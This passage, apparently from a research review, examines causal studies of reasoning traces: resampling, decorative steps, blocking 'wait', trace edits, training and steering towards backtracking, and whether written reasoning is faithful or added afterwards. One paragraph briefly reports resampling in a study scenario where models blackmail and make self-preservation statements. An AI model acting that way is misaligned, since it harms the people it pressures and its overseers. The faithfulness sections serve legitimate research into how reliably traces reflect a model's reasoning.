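Here v is the chance before the stretch, and Var is the variance of the chance after it. The formula assumes the same sampling settings throughout. This is only roughly true, because the original traces were sampled at several temperatures and the continuations at one. The formula applies to any stretch of text, whether or not it contains a failed attempt.

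Some or all of the gain could therefore come from giving the model a fresh start on a problem it had got wrong. The experiment needs a control that goes back over ordinary steps of the same length in the same traces. If that also gained 8 points, the effect would not be specific to failed attempts. Repeating the experiment on correct traces would also help, because selecting those traces biases the result in the opposite direction.

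In three of the four rows, the model did almost as well with a summary of the failed attempt as with no trace of it, which suggests that the full text does more harm than knowing that the attempt failed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that reads only a summary also gets a nearly fresh start. For GPT-oss-120B's first failed attempt, using a summary removed most of the gain from deleting the attempt, and the study doesn't establish why.

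### Do planning and backtracking matter most?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, averaging 144 sentences. They cut each trace before every sentence and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. They measured a sentence's importance as the divergence between the final answers that followed it and those that followed when the model's continuation began with a sentence of clearly different meaning.

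GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Planning and "uncertainty management" (expressing confusion, re-evaluating and backtracking) had the highest importance. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but were less important.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives a different ranking, in which calculations matter most. The difference is clear in a problem that asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Its chance of ending up with the right answer falls steadily until the 13th sentence, where it decides to convert the number to decimal. Its chance then rises sharply, and it eventually finds the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer straight after the 13th sentence doesn't reveal this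 rise, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. Once it has chosen that plan, the calculations follow more or less automatically, so resampling one of them changes little.

Resampling is therefore better suited to showing which sentences steer a trace towards its answer, but the importance score doesn't measure whether that answer is correct. A plan that leads the model to a wrong answer scores as highly as one that leads it to the right one. The test also used problems that the model could easily have got either right or wrong. On a problem it always solves, no sentence could change the answer much. A sentence's position may also matter, since it can change the answer more before the outcome is settled.

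Macar and colleagues addressed another weakness: a model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. They resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, with four models, all types of sentence had roughly equal importance after a single round of resampling. Once the content was gone, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The study had no separate category for backtracking.

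However, this stricter method loses part of the advantage of randomisation. Chance still determines the next sentence, but the researchers then select continuations by what happens later. A trace in which a plan for blackmail never reappears has usually changed course for other reasons, and it will rarely end in blackmail. Part of the measured effect of planning may therefore come from this selection.

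The ranking also depends on the task and the prompt. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the sentence-level method to reasoning from premises that contradict common knowledge. Recalling facts and managing uncertainty mattered most at first. When the prompt had the model start by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation mattered most, and accuracy rose.

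### Steps with little effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, corrupted steps to find out which of them a model uses. An *average treatment effect* is the average difference in an outcome with and without a treatment. Here the treatment is leaving a step's numbers intact instead of changing them slightly. The outcome is the probability of y*, the answer that the model gives after its full trace, when it has to answer immediately after the step. They measure the effect twice:

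Necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step corrupted)

Sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step corrupted)

Score = (|Necessity| + |Sufficiency|) / 2

The second measurement is for steps that repeat other steps. Suppose corrupting a check lowers the probability of y* from 90% to 89% when the original calculation is intact, and from 35% to 15% when the calculation is corrupted too. The check has little effect when the calculation is intact, but the model can use it as a substitute when the calculation is corrupted. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105.

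Steps with a score of 0.005 or less count as "decorative", because corrupting them changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On competition mathematics, the share of decorative steps was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had most of the influence. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

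These figures probably overstate how much of a trace is useless. Like the older method in Bogdan and colleagues' comparison, the score relies on immediate answers. In the hexadecimal problem, the decision to convert to decimal would probably score close to zero, because the model couldn't yet give the answer either way. Consistent with this, later steps score higher on average. Changing numbers is also a poor way to corrupt a plan, because a plan may not contain any numbers.

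A verification step can score low even when it is done correctly, because a check that finds no mistake shouldn't change the answer. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then works through it again to check. The check is correct but counts as decorative. Checks are useful in traces that contain a mistake, and an average over all checks would hide that.

The score also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because the reference answer y* is the model's own answer, right or wrong, and taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. Zhao and colleagues designed it this way to measure whether the model uses a step, not whether the step helps.

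Deleting steps tests their effect on correctness more directly. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when half of the steps were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed first. This shows that the low-scoring steps can be removed together, not just one at a time. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems without writing them, because the remaining steps may contain results that depended on the deleted ones, or even the answer itself.

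### Blocking "wait" and similar words

Blocking happens while the model writes, so it leaves no gaps in the text. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked words that often open a new stretch of reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check", by making them almost impossible to pick each time the model chose its next token. The table shows accuracy without and with blocking on three mathematics competitions, from easiest to hardest.

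| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Traces became shorter, and accuracy changed little in either direction. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so with five runs a 2-point difference is three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may come from the length limit, because a trace that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing counted as wrong. Shortening traces could therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

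Blocking the words doesn't remove verification or backtracking, so the results don't mean that these models can do without them. With the words blocked, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution to one problem and checked its answer in both of the original equations. Blocking does apparently remove some repetition, since the model's normal trace had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. It also removes more than reflection, because the list of blocked words includes "but", "now" and "any".

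Other models did depend on the words. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained on the output of a larger one, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models learn the structure of a trace along with its wording, and can't continue the reasoning properly without the usual cues. On questions about images, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

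Perhaps only some uses of "wait" are dispensable. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied reflections that merely confirm what the model has already written. They noticed that the model tends to start these with a lower probability than other reflections, so they blocked "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 blocks only low-probability uses, while 0.9 blocks nearly all of them. The table shows the change in average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems, in percentage points.

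| Model | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 | Change in length at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.5 | +0.7 | −1.1 | −17.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −8.4% |

Each difference is small enough to be chance, but at a threshold of 0.9 all five models did slightly worse. This fits the idea that a "wait" the model is sure about is more often useful. A threshold of 0.3 lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, but it shortened the traces by only 0.6–6.5%. A threshold of 0.7 shortened them by 5.7–15.5%, and only the smallest model lost more than 0.1 points.

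Redundant reflections are hard to identify from the text alone. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model counts the ways to shelve three mathematics books and five English books with each subject kept together. It reviews its reasoning, gets 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The right number is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, and 4,320 is the count when only the mathematics books have to stay together. The paper presents the example as an affirmation of earlier content, but correcting the answer required a better check at that point rather than a shorter trace.

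### Inserted errors and changes of style

Reasoning models are good at recovering from edits to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Their seven edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, the start of a trace on another topic, and a paraphrase of everything up to that point. The model then continued each edited trace eight times, and they counted the problem as solved if at least five answers were correct.

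In most cases, the models solved nearly all of the problems whatever the edit. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model wrote that this was "not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The study used only problems that all the models had already solved, so its edits could hardly raise accuracy. Feng and colleagues' experiment instead used only traces that had failed.

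These results also help interpret the "decorative" steps. If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the step or corrected the error. When a test lets the model continue reasoning, distinguishing the two requires reading the new text. Forcing an immediate answer leaves little room for a written correction, so it better tests whether the model uses the step, but it shows less about how the step affects a normal trace.

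Paraphrasing did more harm in mathematics than any edit that added false or irrelevant text, even though a manual check of 100 paraphrases found that they kept the original meaning. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply for a few sentences after most edits, but was only 7.6% after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important way for models to recover, and that paraphrasing suppressed it.

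That is plausible, but the paraphrase changed more than the amount of doubt. A non-reasoning model rewrote the whole trace up to that point, so the original model had to continue a long text in an unfamiliar style. The effect on length was also inconsistent, with traces becoming 22–62% shorter for seven models and more than three times as long for the other two. A paraphrase that kept every "wait" and "let me check" would show whether the loss of doubt was responsible.

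The same study ran a more direct test on logic problems by adding the word "Wait" immediately after each edit. When the edit was the start of an unrelated trace, this raised the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points for edits 10% of the way through and by 6.7 points for edits at 90%. When the edit was a wrong step, it never raised the share by as much as 1 point. The added word evidently helps a model notice that it has left the topic. It may help little with wrong steps because models already catch most of them without it, or because they miss the rest even when prompted to look again.

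Accuracy depends far more on which model continues the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over edited traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97.1% of the problems, close to the 99.3% it achieved with its own. The small model solved 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B and 65.3% by itself. A good beginning, like a suggested strategy, is of limited use to a model that can't complete the reasoning.

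### Separating content from style

A partial trace could improve an answer through its content, or because it gives the model more text that looks like reasoning. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities with a method called *trajectory probing*. They took traces from five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions and cut them at every tenth of their length. They then gave each partial trace back to the model and forced it to choose an answer, and repeated the test with three substitutes of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy with the full length of text, compared with no trace.

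| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

The length and general form of a trace explain almost none of the gain by themselves. A trace for another question may contain plans, checks and changes of direction, but it didn't help and sometimes did considerable harm. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasoning about the question being asked. The shuffled trace may keep some of that benefit because it still contains words from the right answer.

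Trajectory probing doesn't show which strategy in the trace produced the useful content. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace, where models often state their answer, so part of the gain may come from reading off that answer. The probe can also introduce errors. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a formatting command for a final answer, which made it favour option A when the researchers forced a choice, so its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace.

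More reasoning also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, models answered 7–11% of questions correctly without a trace but incorrectly with the full trace, compared with 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. Ballon and colleagues then gave stronger models partial traces that had led weaker models to a wrong answer. The stronger models often repeated the mistake if they had to answer immediately, but often backtracked and answered correctly if they could continue reasoning first.

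## Training and steering models towards a strategy

Prompts and edits change individual traces without changing the model. Researchers can also train the model itself on examples that use a strategy, or alter its internal activity while it writes (*steering*). The best-known training experiments measure how much a model improves with further training, not whether a particular trace is right.

### Four behaviours in a number game

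In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

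GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (a form of decomposition) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, Qwen used all four more than Llama did. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, while Llama used few of the four behaviours throughout.

The team then tried giving Llama the behaviours before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of solutions to Countdown problems. One set used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one used all four. The team trained Llama to reproduce 1,000 examples from a set (*fine-tuning*) and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. There were also two control sets, one with empty reasoning traces and one with placeholder tokens matching the length of the traces with all four behaviours.

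Llama improved substantially after fine-tuning on examples of the four behaviours and could match Qwen, but it stayed at about 30–35% with either control. When the examples showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers, Llama did just as well as it had with correct answers.

### The argument, premise by premise

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in self-improvement. Their argument rests on five premises:

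1. *Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts.* This follows from how the method works, since a reward can't reinforce something the model never does. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers independent support. Its base models couldn't produce meaningful backtracking, so they needed fine-tuning on examples first.
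2. *Qwen had the behaviours before training, and Llama largely lacked them.* The counts support this, but the two models also differ in their training data and probably in other skills.
3. *Giving Llama the behaviours closes the gap.* This is the strongest evidence, because the researchers decided which examples Llama saw. However, all five sets included backtracking, so they can't show what the other behaviours would do without it.
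4. *Longer traces alone don't close the gap.* The placeholder control supports this. But it contained no reasoning at all, so any sensible worked solutions might have helped.
5. *The examples don't need right answers.* The test with wrong answers supports this for Countdown. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct sums and correctly rejected attempts, so it can still be a good example of how to search.

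Another experiment used ordinary mathematical text from the web. The team selected one group of documents that showed the behaviours and another that hardly did, and had a model rewrite both as questions with reasoning and answers. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first group followed by reinforcement learning, but improved little when the second group was used instead. The second group did contain real mathematics, but the rewriting instructions asked for the behaviours only in the first, so the rewritten texts may also have differed in other ways, such as how fully they worked through each problem.

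### Improving a model and getting a trace right

These experiments give good evidence that the behaviours, or at least backtracking, help a small model improve at Countdown. They don't show that a trace containing the behaviours is more likely to reach the right answer. In the set with wrong answers, every trace was meant to show the behaviours and none was right.

A strategy with a negative lift can still be essential for improvement. Suppose an untrained model is right in 5% of traces without backtracking and 4% of traces with it, a lift of −1 point, because it backtracks clumsily. With practice, the model learns to backtrack well and reaches 60%, whereas a model that never backtracks gets no higher than 30%. Rejecting backtracking because of its initial lift would have halved the final accuracy. After training, nearly every trace may contain backtracking, which leaves few traces without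 it for comparison.

The association between a strategy and correctness can also reverse during training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) used keywords to count checking in answers to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, checking was more frequent in correct traces than in incorrect ones (3.33 against 1.98 on a normalised scale). After ten training steps, it was less frequent in correct traces (1.65 against 3.67). The counts pool easy and hard problems, so difficulty may explain part of the change, but an association measured on one version of a model need not hold for the next.

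Training can also change how a model words its reasoning. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. A judge would record less verification in the later outputs, although the model was still searching.

### How much backtracking helps

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger control than placeholder tokens. They used a program to generate worked solutions, so they could set the exact number of wrong turns and recoveries in each one. The solutions with no backtracking went straight to the right answer. They fine-tuned three models on these solutions and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table shows the resulting accuracy on three kinds of puzzle. In Arc-1D, the model has to find the rule that transforms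 a small grid.

| Puzzle and model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc-1D, Qwen 7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc-1D, Llama 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
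| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

The Countdown results support Gandhi and colleagues. Training on examples with one backtrack each raised accuracy by 21 to 31 points compared with training on correct solutions without backtracking, and Llama was no longer clearly behind Qwen. But both Qwen models did worse with three backtracks per example than with none. On Arc-1D, backtracking lowered accuracy in every case.

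Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking, but they base this on only three kinds of puzzle, and they built the Arc-1D examples by a different method. The smaller Qwen model scored zero twice on Sudoku, which suggests that training sometimes failed outright, so the best number of backtracks in that case is uncertain.

They only partly replicated the result for wrong answers. In a separate experiment on eight kinds of puzzle, they fine-tuned a model on short traces from an earlier trained version of itself. Traces with wrong answers helped later reinforcement learning on only some of the puzzles.

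Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, reproduced Qwen's improvement on Countdown, with accuracy rising from near zero to about 58%. They also tested fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using correct solutions to the same problems written either as dialogues between invented characters or as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached 38% with the dialogues and 28% with the monologues. Llama reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

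Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversational structure. In their published examples, however, the characters in the dialogues miss the target and start to recalculate, while the monologues go straight to the answer, so backtracking could explain the difference equally well. Comparing the dialogues with monologues that contain as many failed attempts would help separate the two explanations.

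### Steering an internal feature

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called *activations*. Steering adds a fixed pattern to them:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, d for a pattern associated with some feature of text, and s for the steering strength. A negative s steers the model away from the feature.

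Kim and colleagues found their pattern with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!" in a conversation. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, while it worked on 1,024 Countdown problems. A steering strength of +10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Stronger steering in either direction reduced accuracy.

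The comparison used the same problems with and without steering, so steering caused the change in accuracy. Attributing the change to surprise also requires assuming that the feature affects nothing else that matters, and that the steered activations resemble ones the model could produce by itself. The second assumption is doubtful because the feature is normally active on 0.016% of tokens, but steering added it to every token. Steering with random conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than steering with random non-conversational ones, so conversation in general explains little of the 27.7-point gain from the surprise feature.

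A simpler explanation, suggested by the published example, is that steering may have restored the long search the model learned in training, giving it more chances to hit the target. The task is to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model writes one short paragraph and gives an invalid answer that uses numbers it wasn't given. With steering, it opens with "Okay, so I have this problem" and tries many combinations before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The steered trace looks much more like a typical DeepSeek-R1 trace. A fair control would make unsteered traces equally long, for example by adding "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop.

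### How much of the effect passes through verification and backtracking

Steering also increased all four of Gandhi and colleagues' behaviours, including about 5.8 more checks and 0.9 more backtracks per trace. Kim and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the gain in accuracy came through them. In its simplest form, the method splits the total effect in two:

Indirect effect = (effect of steering on the behaviour) × (association between the behaviour and accuracy, with steering held fixed)

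Direct effect = total effect − indirect effect

Suppose steering raises the share of traces with verification from 20% to 80%, and that among traces with the same steering, those with verification are correct 10 percentage points more often. The indirect effect of steering, through verification, is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If steering raises accuracy by 28 points in total, the other 22 points are the direct effect.

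Kim and colleagues estimated an indirect effect of 0.066 through the four behaviours together and a direct effect of 0.228, so about 22% of the total effect passes through the behaviours. They don't give separate figures for verification and backtracking. The caption to their diagram lists verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining as the routes, but not backtracking.

Even the 22% depends on the strong assumption that there are no confounders. The researchers controlled the steering, so its effect on the behaviours is causal. But they did not control which traces with the same steering contained more verification, so that part of the calculation is an association, like lift.

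Countdown could violate this assumption in two ways, which would bias the indirect effect in opposite directions. A longer search contains more checks and is also more likely to reach the target, which would make the indirect effect look too large. A harder puzzle leads to more wrong answers and to more failed attempts, each with a remark that the result doesn't match the target, so the indirect effect would look too small. Random labelling errors can also bias the estimates, usually by shifting part of the indirect effect into the direct effect. The direct effect is whatever the measured behaviours don't account for, which may include the longer search. The judge's counts agreed closely with a person's for verification (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but much less for subgoal setting and backward chaining (0.56 and 0.58).

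In a second analysis, Kim and colleagues asked why two reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary models on 8,262 problems from several benchmarks. The four behaviours by themselves contributed close to zero, while conversational behaviours and emotional tone contributed 0.07. The comparison was observational, and the published contributions add up to about 0.14 although the total is given as 0.26. The analysis therefore doesn't refute the Countdown estimate, but it doesn't support applying that estimate more widely.

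### Training on scrambled traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested whether written reasoning has to be valid for a model to benefit from training on it. It did this by training small models from scratch on school mathematics problems with up to 15 operations. Some models learned from traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences were shuffled. Others learned from traces that belonged to different problems, or from answers alone. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

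| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

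A model trained on traces with the first 10% of sentences scrambled was as accurate as one trained on intact traces, even on problems longer than any in training. None of the traces it produced passed an automatic check of every step, so a model doesn't need a fully valid trace to answer well.

The result doesn't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant. The "10%" version scrambled about 21% of the tokens, but it kept the names and numbers and left the rest of the trace intact. The models learned to begin with a scrambled block, so their traces would fail the check however good the remaining steps were. Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained with 30% scrambling still scored 50 points more than the one trained without traces, so the readable part evidently helped.

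On problems of familiar length, the model trained with traces from other problems reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for the model trained without traces. Writing irrelevant steps therefore gave no benefit and may have done some harm.

The same study shows how training examples can create the appearance of a strategy. In 99.9% of traces for 15-operation problems, models trained on the shortest possible solutions calculated only the quantities they needed, which looks like careful planning. When the training solutions calculated every quantity in the problem, that share fell to 40.2%. These models had only 124 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic problems, so large models may depend less on the form of their examples.

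### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Outcome-based training can change a model's strategies even if nobody asks for the change. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast sharp monthly rises in an index of supply disruptions from recent news and the latest index values. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so its reasoning was not scored.

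On 452 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.1433 to 0.0791. A judge model also recorded how often six behaviours appeared.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Revising an earlier estimate | 33% | 100% |
| Assuming a model of how the index moves | 25% | 96% |
| Treating the change as a statistical process | 48% | 100% |
| Linking evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
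| Combining factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |

The table cannot show whether base rates and updating made the forecasts better, because it compares only two versions of one model, and training changed many things between them. Anything that increased during training would appear alongside the better score, whether it helped or not. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole response at once, so it can also strengthen habits that merely accompany good forecasts. Nyandwi and colleagues found that in mathematics, the behaviours that reasoning models use far more than standard models are often not those with the highest lift.

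The model may have achieved much of its gain by learning to give lower probabilities. Disruptions followed only 10.4% of the test questions. Always forecasting the training period's average rate of 14.9%, regardless of the news, would have lowered the score from 0.1433 to 0.0952, three quarters of the model's improvement to 0.0791. The model could have lowered its probabilities through a written strategy, such as stating a base rate, or by adjusting its forecasts without mentioning one.

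The published example shows that a model can state a base rate without keeping its forecast close to it. The question is whether the index for waste products will rise by more than one standard deviation in a month. Before training, the model answers 20% without citing a base rate. After training, it estimates the probability at 16% if there is no trend and 35% if the latest trend continues, and it answers 30%. Its forecast is therefore further from the 16% base rate than it was before training. The judge's labels don't capture this, because they record only whether a behaviour is present.

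A strategy's use and the model's accuracy don't always rise together. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen on Countdown, shifts to a new approach became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the average number of backtracks per trace almost unchanged (24.2 before and 23.9 after), but correct traces contained more of them. The paper describes this as a shift of backtracking towards problems the model can solve. The same pattern would appear if the model backtracked on each problem as before but solved more of the hard ones, because long traces with many backtracks would move from the incorrect group to the correct one.

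The supply-chain model cites base rates in only half of its traces, so it could provide better evidence about them. Researchers could have it answer each question many times and compare the forecasts that cite a base rate with those that don't. To test whether citing base rates improves the forecasts, they could train two copies with the same reward for accuracy and penalise one whenever it cites a base rate. If the two copies forecast equally well, the written base rates were not responsible for the improvement. If the penalised copy did worse, the penalty might have disrupted other parts of its reasoning, so researchers would need a third copy, penalised for an unrelated habit, as a control.

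## Whether the written strategy is the one the model used

A trace isn't faithful if it describes a strategy that played no part in producing the answer. In the invented central bank forecast, the model multiplies out two scenarios, gets 32%, and later settles on 25%. The line with the sum could have any of three roles:

- It *does the work*. The model needs the result on the page because later steps use it.
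- It *reports work* that the network has already done internally.
- It is *added afterwards*. The model had settled on 25% for other reasons, and the sum only makes the number look derived.

One trace can mix all three. They make different predictions:

| | Does the work | Reports work | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with correct answers | Positive if the model executes the strategy well | Can be just as strong | Positive if the model writes such lines more often when it is right |
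| Editing the text | Changes the answer | Has little effect | Has little effect |
| Internal activity before the line | Doesn't yet contain the result | Contains the strategy's intermediate results | Contains the final answer, but not the intermediate results |

A correlation between a written strategy and correct answers doesn't show whether a line helps produce the answer, reports reasoning done inside the model, or was added afterward. Editing the text can show that a line affects the answer, but the "decorative" steps that models seem to ignore could be either reports or later additions. Distinguishing those two requires examining the model's internals, which gives only indirect evidence. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that nobody knows a model's true reasoning, so every current measure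 of faithfulness is a proxy.

### What a probe can show

Researchers can also use linear probes, the simple classifiers that Nyandwi and colleagues trained on Qwen3-4B's activations, to look for a model's final answer. Each probe calculates:

Score = w · h + b

As in the steering formula, h stands for the activations at one layer. The probe learns w and b from examples. If it can predict the final answer from activations recorded before the trace begins, those activations already contained information about that answer.

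Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five small models on yes-or-no questions. They computed w by taking the average activations before traces that ended in "yes" and subtracting the average before traces that ended in "no". The mean AUC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.91 for judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible and 0.75 for logical deduction. Yet writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points on both tasks. An early reading can therefore predict the model's final answer quite accurately even where the trace still improves the answers.

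A probe may also read information that the model does not use. For example, it can read a hint in the prompt simply because the hint's words are there. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, warns against assuming that a network uses information just because the information is present in it.

Steering is one way to test whether a model used the strategy it wrote. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations while the models wrote, which flipped answers more often than adding random patterns of the same size. In one case, the steered model judged a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible after inventing the premise that he is a basketball player, so the trace had changed to fit the answer. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the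 answer.

Random patterns may also be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, then looked for an internal pattern that encoded this hint and affected the models' later explanations. In the strongest case, the pattern had a clearly larger effect than a random one. But a pattern learned in the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the apparent influence didn't depend on what the hint said.

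Probes can also differ in what they predict. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the chance that a model would be right if it stopped now from the chance that it will be right in the end. A probe trained on the final result could be accurate by detecting easy questions, even before the model has formed an answer.

### Forecasts before any reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies two models trained to forecast, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models give a short answer to each question, usually with several news articles in the prompt, and state the probability that the answer is right.

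For the smaller model, probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.76, though this may partly reflect how hard each question was. The stronger evidence of early answers comes from the larger model. The team gave it an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from a different news source. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

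Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended in the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly sharpens a choice the model has already made.

They used this to save computation. A forced pass gives several candidate answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their spread is the entropy:

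H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

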